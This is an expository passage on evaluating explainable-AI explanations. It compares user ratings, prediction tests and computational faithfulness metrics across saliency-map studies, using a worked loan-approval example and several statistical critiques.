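People often think they understand a complicated system until somebody asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In a 2021 study described by Shymanski and colleagues, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for it in explainable AI. Participants who saw explanations of individual decisions overrated their understanding of the system, especially if they weren't experts in the subject, and they lowered their ratings after taking a test.

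A loan officer, for example, might read explanations of ten approvals, find that each makes sense on its own, and feel familiar with the model. The officer might then discover, when a new applicant has savings and an account but no income, that they can't predict what the model will do.

Baer and colleagues measured both perceived and actual understanding. Their 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted region and learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify them. The AI checked one place in the curve for a peak or a valley. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted region covered that place. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

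| Overlap with the right place | Agreed that they understood how the AI works | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 27% (14 of 51) |
| 70% | 40% | 8% (4 of 50) |
| 55% | 37% | 4% (2 of 48) |

More than a third of the people with the worst explanations felt they understood the AI, but that group predicted it correctly only 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The table probably overstates the gap a little, because some people predicted the AI well but couldn't put the pattern into words.

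Many of these participants still felt that they understood when they gave their ratings after a test. The test gave them no feedback, so they could not learn how badly they had done. Trying to answer questions may be enough to lower some people's confidence, but others need to see their mistakes.

### What only users can report

Questionnaires are still useful, but only for questions that respondents can answer better than anyone else, and there are several of these.

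Users can report how mentally tiring an explanation is, which reading time alone doesn't capture. Two explanations might each take an officer 40 seconds to read, even though one of them is exhausting by the end of the day. Researchers often measure this burden with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on mental workload, which Rong and colleagues list among the common measures in user studies.

A lender can partly measure acceptance by counting how often officers open an explanation. But it can do this only after paying for the system, and the count doesn't show why some officers don't open them. Hoffman and colleagues recall that developers of early medical expert systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. The developers had to listen to the doctors to learn what they objected to.

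Perceived fairness is the judgment of the person affected by a decision. A program can measure whether a model approves different groups at different rates, but it can't calculate whether a refused applicant feels fairly treated. An applicant may resent even a correct decision. Rong and colleagues found no positive effect of explanations on perceived fairness in the studies they reviewed, which no computational metric or decision test would have shown.

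A refused applicant may also care about being given reasons, whether or not the reasons help them get a loan. A lender who sends a letter saying "your savings were too low" treats the applicant as someone who is owed an answer. Whether the applicant experiences the letter that way depends on the applicant, so the evaluator has to ask.

These reports can still mislead a lender that relies on them alone. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study in which empty explanations made people see less bias in decisions by human moderators, but not in decisions by AI. If a vague letter makes applicants feel respected, their ratings will accurately reflect that feeling even though the lender hasn't given them a reason. To claim that it gives real reasons, the lender also needs evidence that the letter is faithful to the model.

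Preferences can also reverse when the task changes, as in the study of meals and fat content. Questions about burden and acceptance are most useful when people answer them after doing their real work.

### Designing a study that uses ratings

Several items measure trust, satisfaction or understanding more reliably than one. If the items for one of these correlate at 0.70 on average, a single item has a reliability of about 0.70 and five have 0.92. Unreliable scores make differences between groups harder to detect, so a study needs more participants. To detect a true difference of d = 0.5 with 80 per cent power, an evaluator would need about 91 people per group with one item and about 70 with five, and the four extra questions take less than a minute to answer.

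A placebo explanation, which is uninformative but contains nothing false, shows how much of a rating comes from receiving any explanation at all. It should match the real explanation in length, layout and timing. For the loan model, it could list the applicant's four features and state that the model considered all of them. Explanation B wouldn't work as a placebo because it is wrong.

Asking about understanding both before and after a test shows whether the feeling survives. The lender could combine the placebo and the test in one study:

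1. A random draw assigns officers to explanation A, the placebo or no explanation, and all of them study the same past decisions.
2. The officers rate how well they understand the model, on several items.
3. They predict the model's decisions on the six applicants chosen earlier to separate right from wrong beliefs, without feedback.
4. They answer the same rating items again.

The results might look like this:

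| Group | Rating before the test | Rating after the test | Correct predictions out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4.1 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Placebo | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| No explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Before the test, explanation A beats no explanation by 0.9 points, and the placebo does so by 0.8. From these ratings alone, the lender would have learned only that officers like to receive some explanation. After the test, the placebo's advantage shrinks to 0.1 points, while A's grows to 1.1. The group without explanations also shows how far ratings fall for reasons other than losing faith in an explanation.

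The evaluator should not show officers their test scores until they have given the second rating. Otherwise, an officer who has just seen "2 out of 6" may give a low rating just because of that score, and the questionnaire would then add no information beyond the test.

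## Checking computed scores against user understanding

Evaluators who rely on computational metrics usually assume more faithful explanations help users understand the model better. Researchers have tested this assumption in two ways. In a correlational study, they collect explanations from existing methods, score each one, and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. In an experiment, they make explanations that differ only in faithfulness, randomly assign people to them, and compare how well each group understands the model.

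### When a lower score makes no difference

The table below puts the four shares from the loan example in different orders. The score is the correlation between the shares and the model's weights. The last column shows how many of the 16 decisions an officer would predict correctly by using the shares as weights and approving anyone with at least 6 points out of 10.

| Explanation | Shares (income, record, savings, account) | Score | Correct predictions out of 16 |
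|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 16 |
| Record and savings swapped | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Savings and account swapped | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.8 | 14 |
| B (reversed) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1 | 12 |

Swapping the repayment record and savings lowers the score to 0.8, but the officer still predicts every decision correctly. Swapping savings and the bank account also lowers it to 0.8, even though the officer then gets two predictions wrong.

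All four explanations contain the same numbers, so they have the same entropy and layout. If the lender gave each one to a different group of officers, any difference in the groups' predictions beyond chance would come from the order of the shares. Correlational studies don't have this control.

### Comparing methods that already exist

Gomez and colleagues propose a correlational study for saliency maps. Users would see maps from several methods and predict the network's outputs. Researchers would then rank the methods by how much they improved users' accuracy and compare this ranking with the ones the metrics produce.

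Saliency methods differ in how their maps look as well as in faithfulness, with some producing a few smooth regions and others scattered dots. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, describes a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues in which people classified images from the parts that four methods had selected. People were more accurate with connected regions than with pixelated ones, and their results didn't match the computed faithfulness scores. If the most faithful method also produces the most cluttered maps, the clutter can hide any benefit of faithfulness, while if its maps are the tidiest, faithfulness may get credit for the effect of tidiness.

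A second difficulty is the small number of methods. With six methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Recruiting more people makes each method's result more precise but doesn't lower this threshold. Gomez and colleagues also point out that saliency maps seem to have little effect on users' understanding, so the differences between methods may be too small to observe.

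*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a forward-simulation study of six saliency methods on three sets of images, with 1,150 participants. The researchers scored each method's usefulness by how much its maps improved people's predictions. They then compared these scores with deletion, insertion and μFidelity (another name for the faithfulness correlation).

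They found no clear link between faithfulness scores and usefulness. On some image sets, methods with better faithfulness scores were less useful, and Baer and colleagues think this may be because those methods produced more complex maps. Colin and colleagues also plotted complexity against usefulness, but six methods are too few to separate the effects of complexity and faithfulness.

The maps' usefulness also depended on the task. They helped people detect a classifier's bias and work out its visual strategy, but did not help them understand its failures. A metric that predicts usefulness for one task might therefore not predict it for another.

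### A heatmap that ignored the model

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether metrics predict how well people judge a classifier's outputs. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

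The researchers took 150 correctly classified photographs from each set and gave every heatmap three scores. The first was the pointing game. The second was intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and a box that people had drawn around the object, divided by the total area the two covered. The third counted a hit if a box drawn around the highlighted region had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

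They then correlated these scores with users' accuracy across images, separately for each method. This avoids comparing smooth maps from one method with speckled maps from another. But in some photographs, the object is large and central, which makes it easy for people to recognise and for a heatmap to cover. This could produce a correlation even if the heatmap didn't help anyone.

Even so, the correlations were small. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for the shared area and 0.15 for the hits. For Grad-CAM on the dog dataset, and for the Extremal Perturbation method on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

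This is weaker evidence against faithfulness metrics than it seems. All three scores measure overlap with a human-drawn box, which isn't the same as faithfulness. Users' accuracy was also noisy, because only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation. If differences between images account for a fifth of the variation in whether one person answers correctly, the average of two people has a reliability of 0.33, and a true correlation of 0.38 would shrink to 0.22.

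Comparing groups is more informative. One group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph without using any information about the classifier. Another saw three similar training photographs with the same label. The table gives average accuracy, including on photographs the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

| What users saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
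|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, how well people did didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap, although one kind didn't depend on the classifier. On dogs, people who saw that kind did significantly better than those who saw Extremal Perturbation. The similar photographs helped most on ImageNet, but none of the three metrics could have predicted this, because they only score heatmaps.

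The result for dogs partly reflects the choice of images. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of them, and people who saw the noticeable-object heatmap rejected the classifier's labels more often. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group's average.

Nguyen and colleagues note that people often decided correctly even when the heatmap missed the object. They could look at the whole photograph and recognise what was in it. A task like this can show whether heatmaps help people check labels, but it is a poor test of whether faithful explanations teach people how a model works.

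### Setting faithfulness at fixed levels

Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. People classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with AI help, and wrong explanations made their answers worse. But a deliberately wrong explanation is an extreme case, and evaluators usually have to choose between explanations that are all partly right. The experiments also measured people's own answers, which can get worse because people trust bad advice, even if their understanding of the model hasn't changed.

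In their study of highlighted curves, Baer and colleagues therefore tested how four levels of faithfulness affected forward simulation. Each of the 200 participants saw only one level. The researchers made each 200-point curve by adding a peak or valley to a random wandering line. The added peak or valley covered 30 points at a random place and determined the simulated AI's classification. The wandering line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one.

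The fully correct heatmap covered the right 30 points. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways by about 4.5, 9 or 13.5 points, so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of them. The colours, smoothness and amount of added noise stayed the same. Even the fully correct heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because people still had to see whether it covered a peak or a valley.

Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout. Guessing would get half the answers right.

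| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 |

The researchers registered five comparisons before collecting the data and ran two tests on each. They used a significance test to check whether accuracy was lower in the group with the less correct heatmaps. If the result was not significant, there may have been no drop, or the study may have been too small to detect one. They therefore added a non-inferiority test to check whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20 answers.

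| Comparison | Drop in points (95% interval) | p, any drop | p, drop below 10 points | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 (−1.7 to 14.8) | 0.059 | 0.206 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 (7.0 to 22.2) | < 0.001 | 0.886 | Meaningful reduction |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 (9.0 to 24.0) | < 0.001 | 0.956 | Meaningful reduction |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 (1.9 to 14.2) | 0.006 | 0.267 | Meaningful reduction |
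| 70% to 55% | 1.9 (−3.2 to 7.0) | 0.232 | 0.001 | No meaningful difference |

The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive because neither test gave a significant result. The measured drop was 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.2 points. It had to be larger than 6.9 points to count as a reduction, or smaller than 3.1 points to rule out a loss of 10. The data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of nearly three answers in 20.

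The label "meaningful reduction" means that accuracy fell and that the researchers couldn't rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They haven't shown that the fall was that large, because all three intervals with this label also include smaller falls. There is good evidence that accuracy fell, since the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for running five comparisons.

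Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent faithfulness, below which further errors make little difference. A steady decline would produce much the same pattern, because accuracy would level off once it reached chance. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points and then by 8.1 points over two equal steps, which left the 70 per cent group only 4.4 points above guessing. Another drop of that size would have taken the next group below chance. The experiment shows that faithfulness affected understanding in this task, but four levels are too few to establish a threshold.

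### Who learned the rule

Few people in the group with fully correct heatmaps scored near its average of 69 per cent. Their scores formed two clusters, one high and one close to guessing. Twenty-three of the 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the classifications correctly. If the other 28 had all been guessing, the 23 would have averaged about 92 per cent, and the whole group would have had a standard deviation of about 23 points, very close to the actual figure. When the heatmaps were only 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody scored above 75 per cent.

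Less faithful heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Averages alone would not show this. For a lender, it matters whether all its loan officers understand the model moderately well or half of them understand it and the rest are guessing.

Some participants may have failed because they didn't know how to read the heatmap. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath. Better instructions might have helped them more than a better explanation method.

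Accurate prediction also didn't guarantee that people could state the rule. Of the 23 most accurate people in the group with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain their accuracy, because somebody guessing has only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. The 11 who didn't name the right rule must have learned something useful that they couldn't put into words, or that the researchers didn't recognise in a short written answer.

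In the 85 per cent group, 17 people named the right rule, three more than with fully correct heatmaps, but only eight of the 17 predicted at least 80 per cent of the model's outputs correctly. A metric that predicts how well people forecast outputs may therefore not predict how well they can explain the model.

### Whether ratings track accuracy when explanations are correct

The five satisfaction ratings in this study correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlations with accuracy, averaged over the four groups, were no higher than 0.24.

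In an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues looked at each group separately. The correlations between ratings and accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 for fully correct heatmaps, and most were close to zero in the other groups. They conclude that ratings correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, and suggest that ratings may be least informative where evaluators most need them.

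A simpler explanation for the two groups with the least faithful heatmaps is that almost everyone was near chance, so there was little real difference in accuracy for the ratings to reflect. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11.2 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points.

A standard formula for tests scored right or wrong, Kuder-Richardson 21, estimates how much of the variation is real. If m is a group's average accuracy and v is the variance of its scores, both as proportions, then for 20 questions

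real share = (20/19) × (1 − m(1 − m) ÷ (20v))

| Overlap | Share of variation that is real | Correlation between ratings and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| 85% | 67% | Mostly near zero; 0.25 for helpfulness |
| 70% | 29% | Near zero |
| 55% | 21% | Mostly near zero; 0.22 for helpfulness |

If ratings rose with real accuracy at the same rate in every group, the smaller differences in real accuracy in the 70 and 55 per cent groups would reduce the correlations there to below 0.1. The near-zero results in those groups therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the faithfulness of an explanation changes how well people judge their own understanding.

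This account is weaker for the 85 per cent group, where two-thirds of the variation was real. The same assumption predicts correlations of about 0.17 to 0.27. Helpfulness fits this prediction, but the correlations for most of the other ratings are lower. With 51 people, the margin of error around a correlation of zero is about ±0.28, so the lower correlations may be due to chance. The evidence that ratings track accuracy only under correct explanations comes mainly from this group. The claim needs a larger study in which people given imperfect explanations still differ clearly in what they have learned.

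Baer and colleagues also split the group with fully correct heatmaps at 80 per cent accuracy. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among the more accurate people and −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest. The same objection applies, because many of the less accurate people were close to guessing. The researchers advise caution because they split people by the outcome they were trying to relate to the ratings.

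### Replacing user studies or adding to them

Some researchers think metrics can partly replace user studies. Gomez and colleagues argue that metrics are necessary because user studies are expensive and hard to design, and most machine-learning researchers aren't used to running experiments with people. They still say that all the metrics they discuss should be tested against a user study.

Cost is a weaker argument against user studies when the tasks are simple and the participants are lay people. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 for each method in each scenario, or $900 for all 18 combinations. Baer and colleagues paid their participants £600 in total. Designing a good study is still difficult, and experts cost much more.

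Müller and colleagues provide some support for partly replacing user studies with computed measures. They had people and a neural network classify photographs from the same selected parts. When saliency methods had chosen the parts, people and the network largely agreed on which were easy to classify. Parts chosen by Grad-CAM worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but badly for objects, and the reverse was true of XRAI. An evaluator could have used the network to predict which method would suit people for each type of image.

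But people and the network disagreed about parts that other people had chosen, so the network's results can't replace people's in general. The task also tested whether people could recognise an image, not whether they understood a classifier. Müller and colleagues conclude that tests with people should complement faithfulness metrics. Baer and colleagues also see value in metrics but want researchers to validate them against human results.

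The experiment with curves supports replacing user studies with computed scores in some cases. None of the 98 people with heatmaps at 70 or 55 per cent scored above 75 per cent. If a program could show that an explanation was that far off, an evaluator working on a similar task could reasonably reject it without a user study. The evidence doesn't support using a metric to choose between two fairly good methods, because the comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, and Baer and colleagues consider gaps of that size plausible between real methods.

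Even the limited form depends on estimating the overlap, which nobody tested in this experiment. The researchers knew the right place on each curve and could calculate the overlap exactly. With a real model, an evaluator usually has to rely on deletion or a similar test, and a deletion score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to an overlap of 70 per cent.

The view that metrics only complement user studies has firmer support, because 28 of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps still predicted less than 80 per cent of the classifications correctly. A high score is therefore not enough to show that users will understand. But the correlational studies were too imprecise to show that the scores are irrelevant to users, and in the experiment, faithfulness did affect how well people predicted the AI.

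A lender could justify replacing some user studies with a computed metric by first testing the metric on its own loan officers. It would give groups of officers explanations at several levels of faithfulness, in the format it plans to use, and find the lowest level at which they still predict the model's output well. After minor updates to the model, it could use the metric to check that explanations still reach that level. A new format, a different kind of user or a substantially different model would require another study.

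User studies can't replace metrics either. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people who saw the noticeable-object heatmap judged ImageNet labels about as accurately as people who saw Grad-CAM, so their accuracy would not have revealed that the heatmap contained no information about the classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights would have revealed this, because the heatmap would have stayed the same.

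## Interpreting results when the families disagree

A lender that runs a questionnaire, a prediction test and a set of computational metrics may find that they favour different explanations. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found this kind of disagreement when they applied all three families to the same saliency methods. Some of it shrinks or disappears on a closer look at their figures.

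### Three saliency methods and one classifier

One study compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME as explanations of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The researchers recruited graduates in information and communication technology and randomly assigned each person to one method. The text gives a final sample of 168, but the tables are based on 166.

Participants worked through 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the classifier gets right. They then predicted whether it would be right or wrong on each of six more photographs. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

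The table shows the Grad-CAM group's average and how much the other groups' averages differed from it, with 95 per cent intervals. Ratings are out of 5. In the last two rows, lower is better.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.98 | −0.07 (−0.30 to 0.17) | −0.11 (−0.33 to 0.11) |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | −0.01 (−0.36 to 0.33) | +0.06 (−0.26 to 0.38) |
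| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | −0.03 (−0.39 to 0.34) | +0.05 (−0.29 to 0.38) |
| Trustworthiness of the classifier | 3.74 | −0.07 (−0.33 to 0.19) | −0.18 (−0.42 to 0.06) |
| Error in estimating class accuracy (points) | 18.1 | +2.2 (0.2 to 4.2) | +3.2 (1.3 to 5.1) |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | +2 points (−1 to 5) | +3 points (1 to 6) |

Kares and colleagues conclude that the three families of measures do not agree. None of the subjective ratings differed significantly between Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME. Grad-CAM users misjudged the classifier's accuracy by 18.1 points on average, significantly less than the 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. But Guided Backpropagation had the best score on four of the seven computational metrics.

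### Were the ratings really equal?

A non-significant difference doesn't show that the groups are alike. To check that, an evaluator can use an equivalence test, a two-sided version of Baer and colleagues' non-inferiority test. The evaluator decides in advance how small a difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the 90 per cent interval lies entirely within those bounds. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, combines this with the ordinary test of difference, which gives four possible results:

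| Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval within the bounds? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The groups differ |
| Yes | Yes | The groups differ, but too little to matter |
| No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter |
| No | No | The result is inconclusive |

If only differences of half a point or more matter, the ratings for Grad-CAM are equivalent to those for each of the other methods. Even the wider 95 per cent intervals stay within half a point of zero. If a quarter of a point matters, all eight comparisons are inconclusive.

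Half a point is a generous bound for satisfaction. The width of the intervals implies that satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so half a point is roughly 0.85 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a large effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends justifying the bounds by what would change a decision, and stating them prominently.

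The same calculation weakens the claim that ratings and performance disagree. Grad-CAM's advantage over Guided Backpropagation in estimating accuracy was about 0.43 standard deviations. The 90 per cent interval for satisfaction also includes an advantage of that size for Grad-CAM. So people may have liked Grad-CAM better by about as much as it helped them, without the study detecting it.

The study was also too small for the effect it was designed to detect. Kares and colleagues aimed for 174 people to detect an effect of f = 0.175, where f measures how far apart the group averages are. But detecting an effect of that size with three groups and 80 per cent power takes about 315 people. By Lakens's calculations, showing that two groups are equivalent to within half a standard deviation takes about 70 people in each group, and the groups in this study averaged 55.

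### What Grad-CAM's lead can show

Every group in the study saw a map, so the results can't show that Grad-CAM helped anyone. Grad-CAM may have improved people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy, or the other two methods may have made them worse. People who saw only the photographs might have done as well as those who saw Grad-CAM maps.

The lead may also come from how the maps were displayed. The researchers showed Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph. LIME's maps had a faint photograph behind them and Guided Backpropagation's had none, although the original photograph always appeared above the map. Kares and colleagues suggest this mattered little, because users didn't prefer any of the methods. This argument is weak because they also say the ratings gave little insight into how useful the maps were.

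The evidence that Grad-CAM outperformed LIME is stronger than the evidence that it outperformed Guided Backpropagation. LIME did significantly worse than Grad-CAM on both tasks. Guided Backpropagation did significantly worse on only one (p = 0.03), and that difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons.

### A metric read backwards

The next table gives the computational scores. Bold marks the best score in each row according to the paper.

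| Metric | Better, according to the paper | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Lower | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
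| Energy pointing game | Higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Monotonicity measures the correlation between the saliency values and the class probability as a program inserts pixels. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside boxes people drew around the object.

The paper treats low sparseness as a sign of a concise map. But the researchers calculated it with Quantus, an open-source toolkit whose documentation defines sparseness as a Gini index and lists higher scores as better. In the documentation of another toolkit, by deel-ai, a higher score also means that fewer features have most of the importance. The paper's scores support this interpretation too. Entropy is lower for more concentrated maps, and it is lowest for Guided Backpropagation and highest for Grad-CAM. Sparseness ranks the methods in the same order if higher scores mean more concentrated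 maps, and in exactly the opposite order if lower scores do, as the paper assumes.

With the direction corrected, Guided Backpropagation is best on five metrics instead of four, and Grad-CAM is best only on insertion. This slightly increases the conflict between computational scores and users' performance.

That doesn't make Guided Backpropagation the most faithful method. Sparseness and entropy don't measure whether the explanation matches the model, and the energy pointing game gives maps a higher score for covering the object whether or not the classifier used it. Guided Backpropagation came last on insertion, one of the three faithfulness metrics. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of such tests depend on how many pixels the program changes at a time, what it replaces them with and which class it scores. Here the deletion test turned pixels black, while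 the insertion test started from a blurred photograph. Guided Backpropagation highlights thin edges all over the object, so blacking them out may damage the photograph more than blacking out one of Grad-CAM's smooth regions.

A more serious reason for doubt is that Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, while Grad-CAM passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes how far such failures generalise. Even so, it is risky to follow Kares and colleagues' suggestion that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, a suggestion for which they call the evidence inconclusive. An auditor should first run the randomisation test on the classifier in question.

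### Links that depend on twelve classes

Kares and colleagues also tested whether each metric was associated with people's errors in estimating accuracy. A positive number below means that higher metric values went with larger errors. Significant results are in bold.

| Metric | Sign expected if better scores help | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | − | −6.85 | 0.54 | **9.54** |
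| Deletion | + | 2.36 | **43.43** | **24.32** |
| Monotonicity | − | −5.53 | **32.37** | −0.86 |
| Sparseness | − (+ in the paper) | 13.97 | **−46.33** | **−13.33** |
| Entropy | + | **−15.26** | **9.03** | −1.38 |
| Average sensitivity | + | **−305.60** | −1.63 | **−95.04** |
| Energy pointing game | − | **−13.80** | **−17.78** | −5.38 |

The sizes cannot be compared between rows because the metrics have different scales. For Guided Backpropagation, a deletion score that was 0.05 higher went with an error about 2.2 points larger.

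Twelve of the 21 results are significant. Five of those have the expected sign under the paper's reading of sparseness, and seven do when that reading is corrected. The text also lists an unexpected entropy result under Guided Backpropagation, but the table lists it under Grad-CAM.

The correction weakens Kares and colleagues' warning that developers may have to choose between concise maps and maps that people understand. In three of the four significant results for sparseness and entropy, more concentrated maps are now associated with smaller errors. The exception is Grad-CAM's entropy result, where they are associated with larger errors.

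The p-values overstate the strength of all these results. Everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each metric had only 12 different values per group, one for each class. The statistical model accounted for some people being better at the task, but not for some classes being harder. If a classifier does unexpectedly badly on one class, nearly everyone will overestimate its performance on that class, and the model treats their errors as dozens of independent pieces of evidence about the metric.

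Suppose 50 people see the same 12 classes, no metric has any real link with their errors, and differences between classes account for a fifth of the variation that remains after allowing for participants. The standard error is then too small by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 3.3. A test meant to have a 5 per cent false positive rate has a rate of about 55 per cent, so 21 tests would produce about 12 significant results on average. If classes account for only a twentieth of the variation, the average falls to about six. Kares and colleagues found 12 significant results, split almost evenly between expected and unexpected signs, which is roughly what chance could produce.

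Psychologists have known for decades that ignoring differences between test items can produce false positives. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, cite work in which this often pushed the false positive rate above 50 per cent under realistic conditions. Their own simulations showed the most distortion with many participants and few items. In *Data aggregation can lead to biased inferences in Bayesian linear mixed models* (2022), false positives rose steadily as the items varied more, unless the analysis modelled the items separately.

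An analyst could correct the model by adding a term for each class, as *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends for such experiments. A simpler check is to average people's errors for each class and correlate the averages with the metric values. With 12 classes, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, and detecting a true correlation of 0.4 with 80 per cent power takes about 47 classes. Showing different people different classes also helps.

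The energy pointing game could predict people's errors without measuring how well the maps explained the classifier, and testing more classes would not rule this out. The researchers had told participants that a map highlighting the object's distinctive features suggests a good classifier. People who followed this advice would give high estimates of the classifier's accuracy when the map covered the object. If the classifier was right on most classes, those estimates would be closer to the truth.

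### Checking that a conflict is real

Several of these problems would have been cheap to catch. Before explaining a conflict between families, an evaluator can make five checks:

1. Run every metric on explanations whose order is known. In the loan example, equal shares have a Gini index of 0 and the lopsided explanation has 0.70, which shows at once that higher means more concentrated.
2. Put each user comparison into one of Lakens's four categories, and leave inconclusive results out of the conflict.
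3. Confirm that all three families evaluated the same explanations of the same model, in the same display.
4. Compare user results with those of a group that saw no explanation and, for ratings, a group that saw a placebo.
5. Confirm a faithfulness result with a different type of test, such as randomisation after deletion.

The third check also applies to retrained models. The Quantus *User guidelines* point out that a retrained model may switch to a correlated feature, and a correct explanation will change with it. The explanation method then looks unstable even though it described both models correctly. A lender that computed its metrics before an update and tested its officers afterwards could mistake the effect of this change for a disagreement between families.

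### What each pattern calls for

If the measures still disagree after these checks, the pattern of disagreement suggests what to test next. In the table, an explanation is "faithful" if it passed at least two types of faithfulness test, "useful" if people did better with it than with no explanation, and "liked" if they rated it above a placebo.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test | What the evaluator may report |
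|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful but unusable | The format is confusing, something the task needs is missing, or the explanation answers a different question | Same content in a new format, with the missing information added | It reflects the model; no benefit to users found on this task |
| Liked but useless | It is pleasant or familiar, or the task was too easy or too hard to show a benefit | A harder or easier task, with ratings before and after it | Users like it; no evidence that it helps them |
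| Useful but unfaithful | It helps people see the case itself, leaks the answer, or has errors that don't affect this task; or the metric is at fault | Explanations from a randomised model, shown to another group | It helps with this task; not that it gives the model's reasons |
| Faithful and useful but disliked | It takes effort, or shows people something unwelcome about the model | Interviews, then a trial in daily work | Both benefits, along with the low ratings |
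| All favourable | The explanation may be good, or the model easy to explain | New cases and new users | Each result separately, with its task and users |
| None favourable | The explanation may be bad, or the tests too weak | A correct explanation of a known model, in the same tests | No benefit found; "it doesn't work" only if the known explanation does well |

In the first pattern, evaluators may wrongly blame the users. Suppose loan officers study explanation A, whose shares are all correct, and do little better on the six test applicants than officers who saw no explanation. The shares don't show that approval takes 6 points. An officer who has learned all four weights but thinks approval takes 7 will wrongly reject two of the six applicants. A faithfulness test can't find this gap because nothing in the explanation is wrong. The lender could state the threshold and retest the officers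 before trying another method.

Sometimes an explanation doesn't address the user's question. Elisha and colleagues argue that users may want a contrast that most faithfulness metrics don't test. For example, a loan officer comparing two similar applicants may need to know why the model approved only one, and a faithful account of either decision alone may not tell them.

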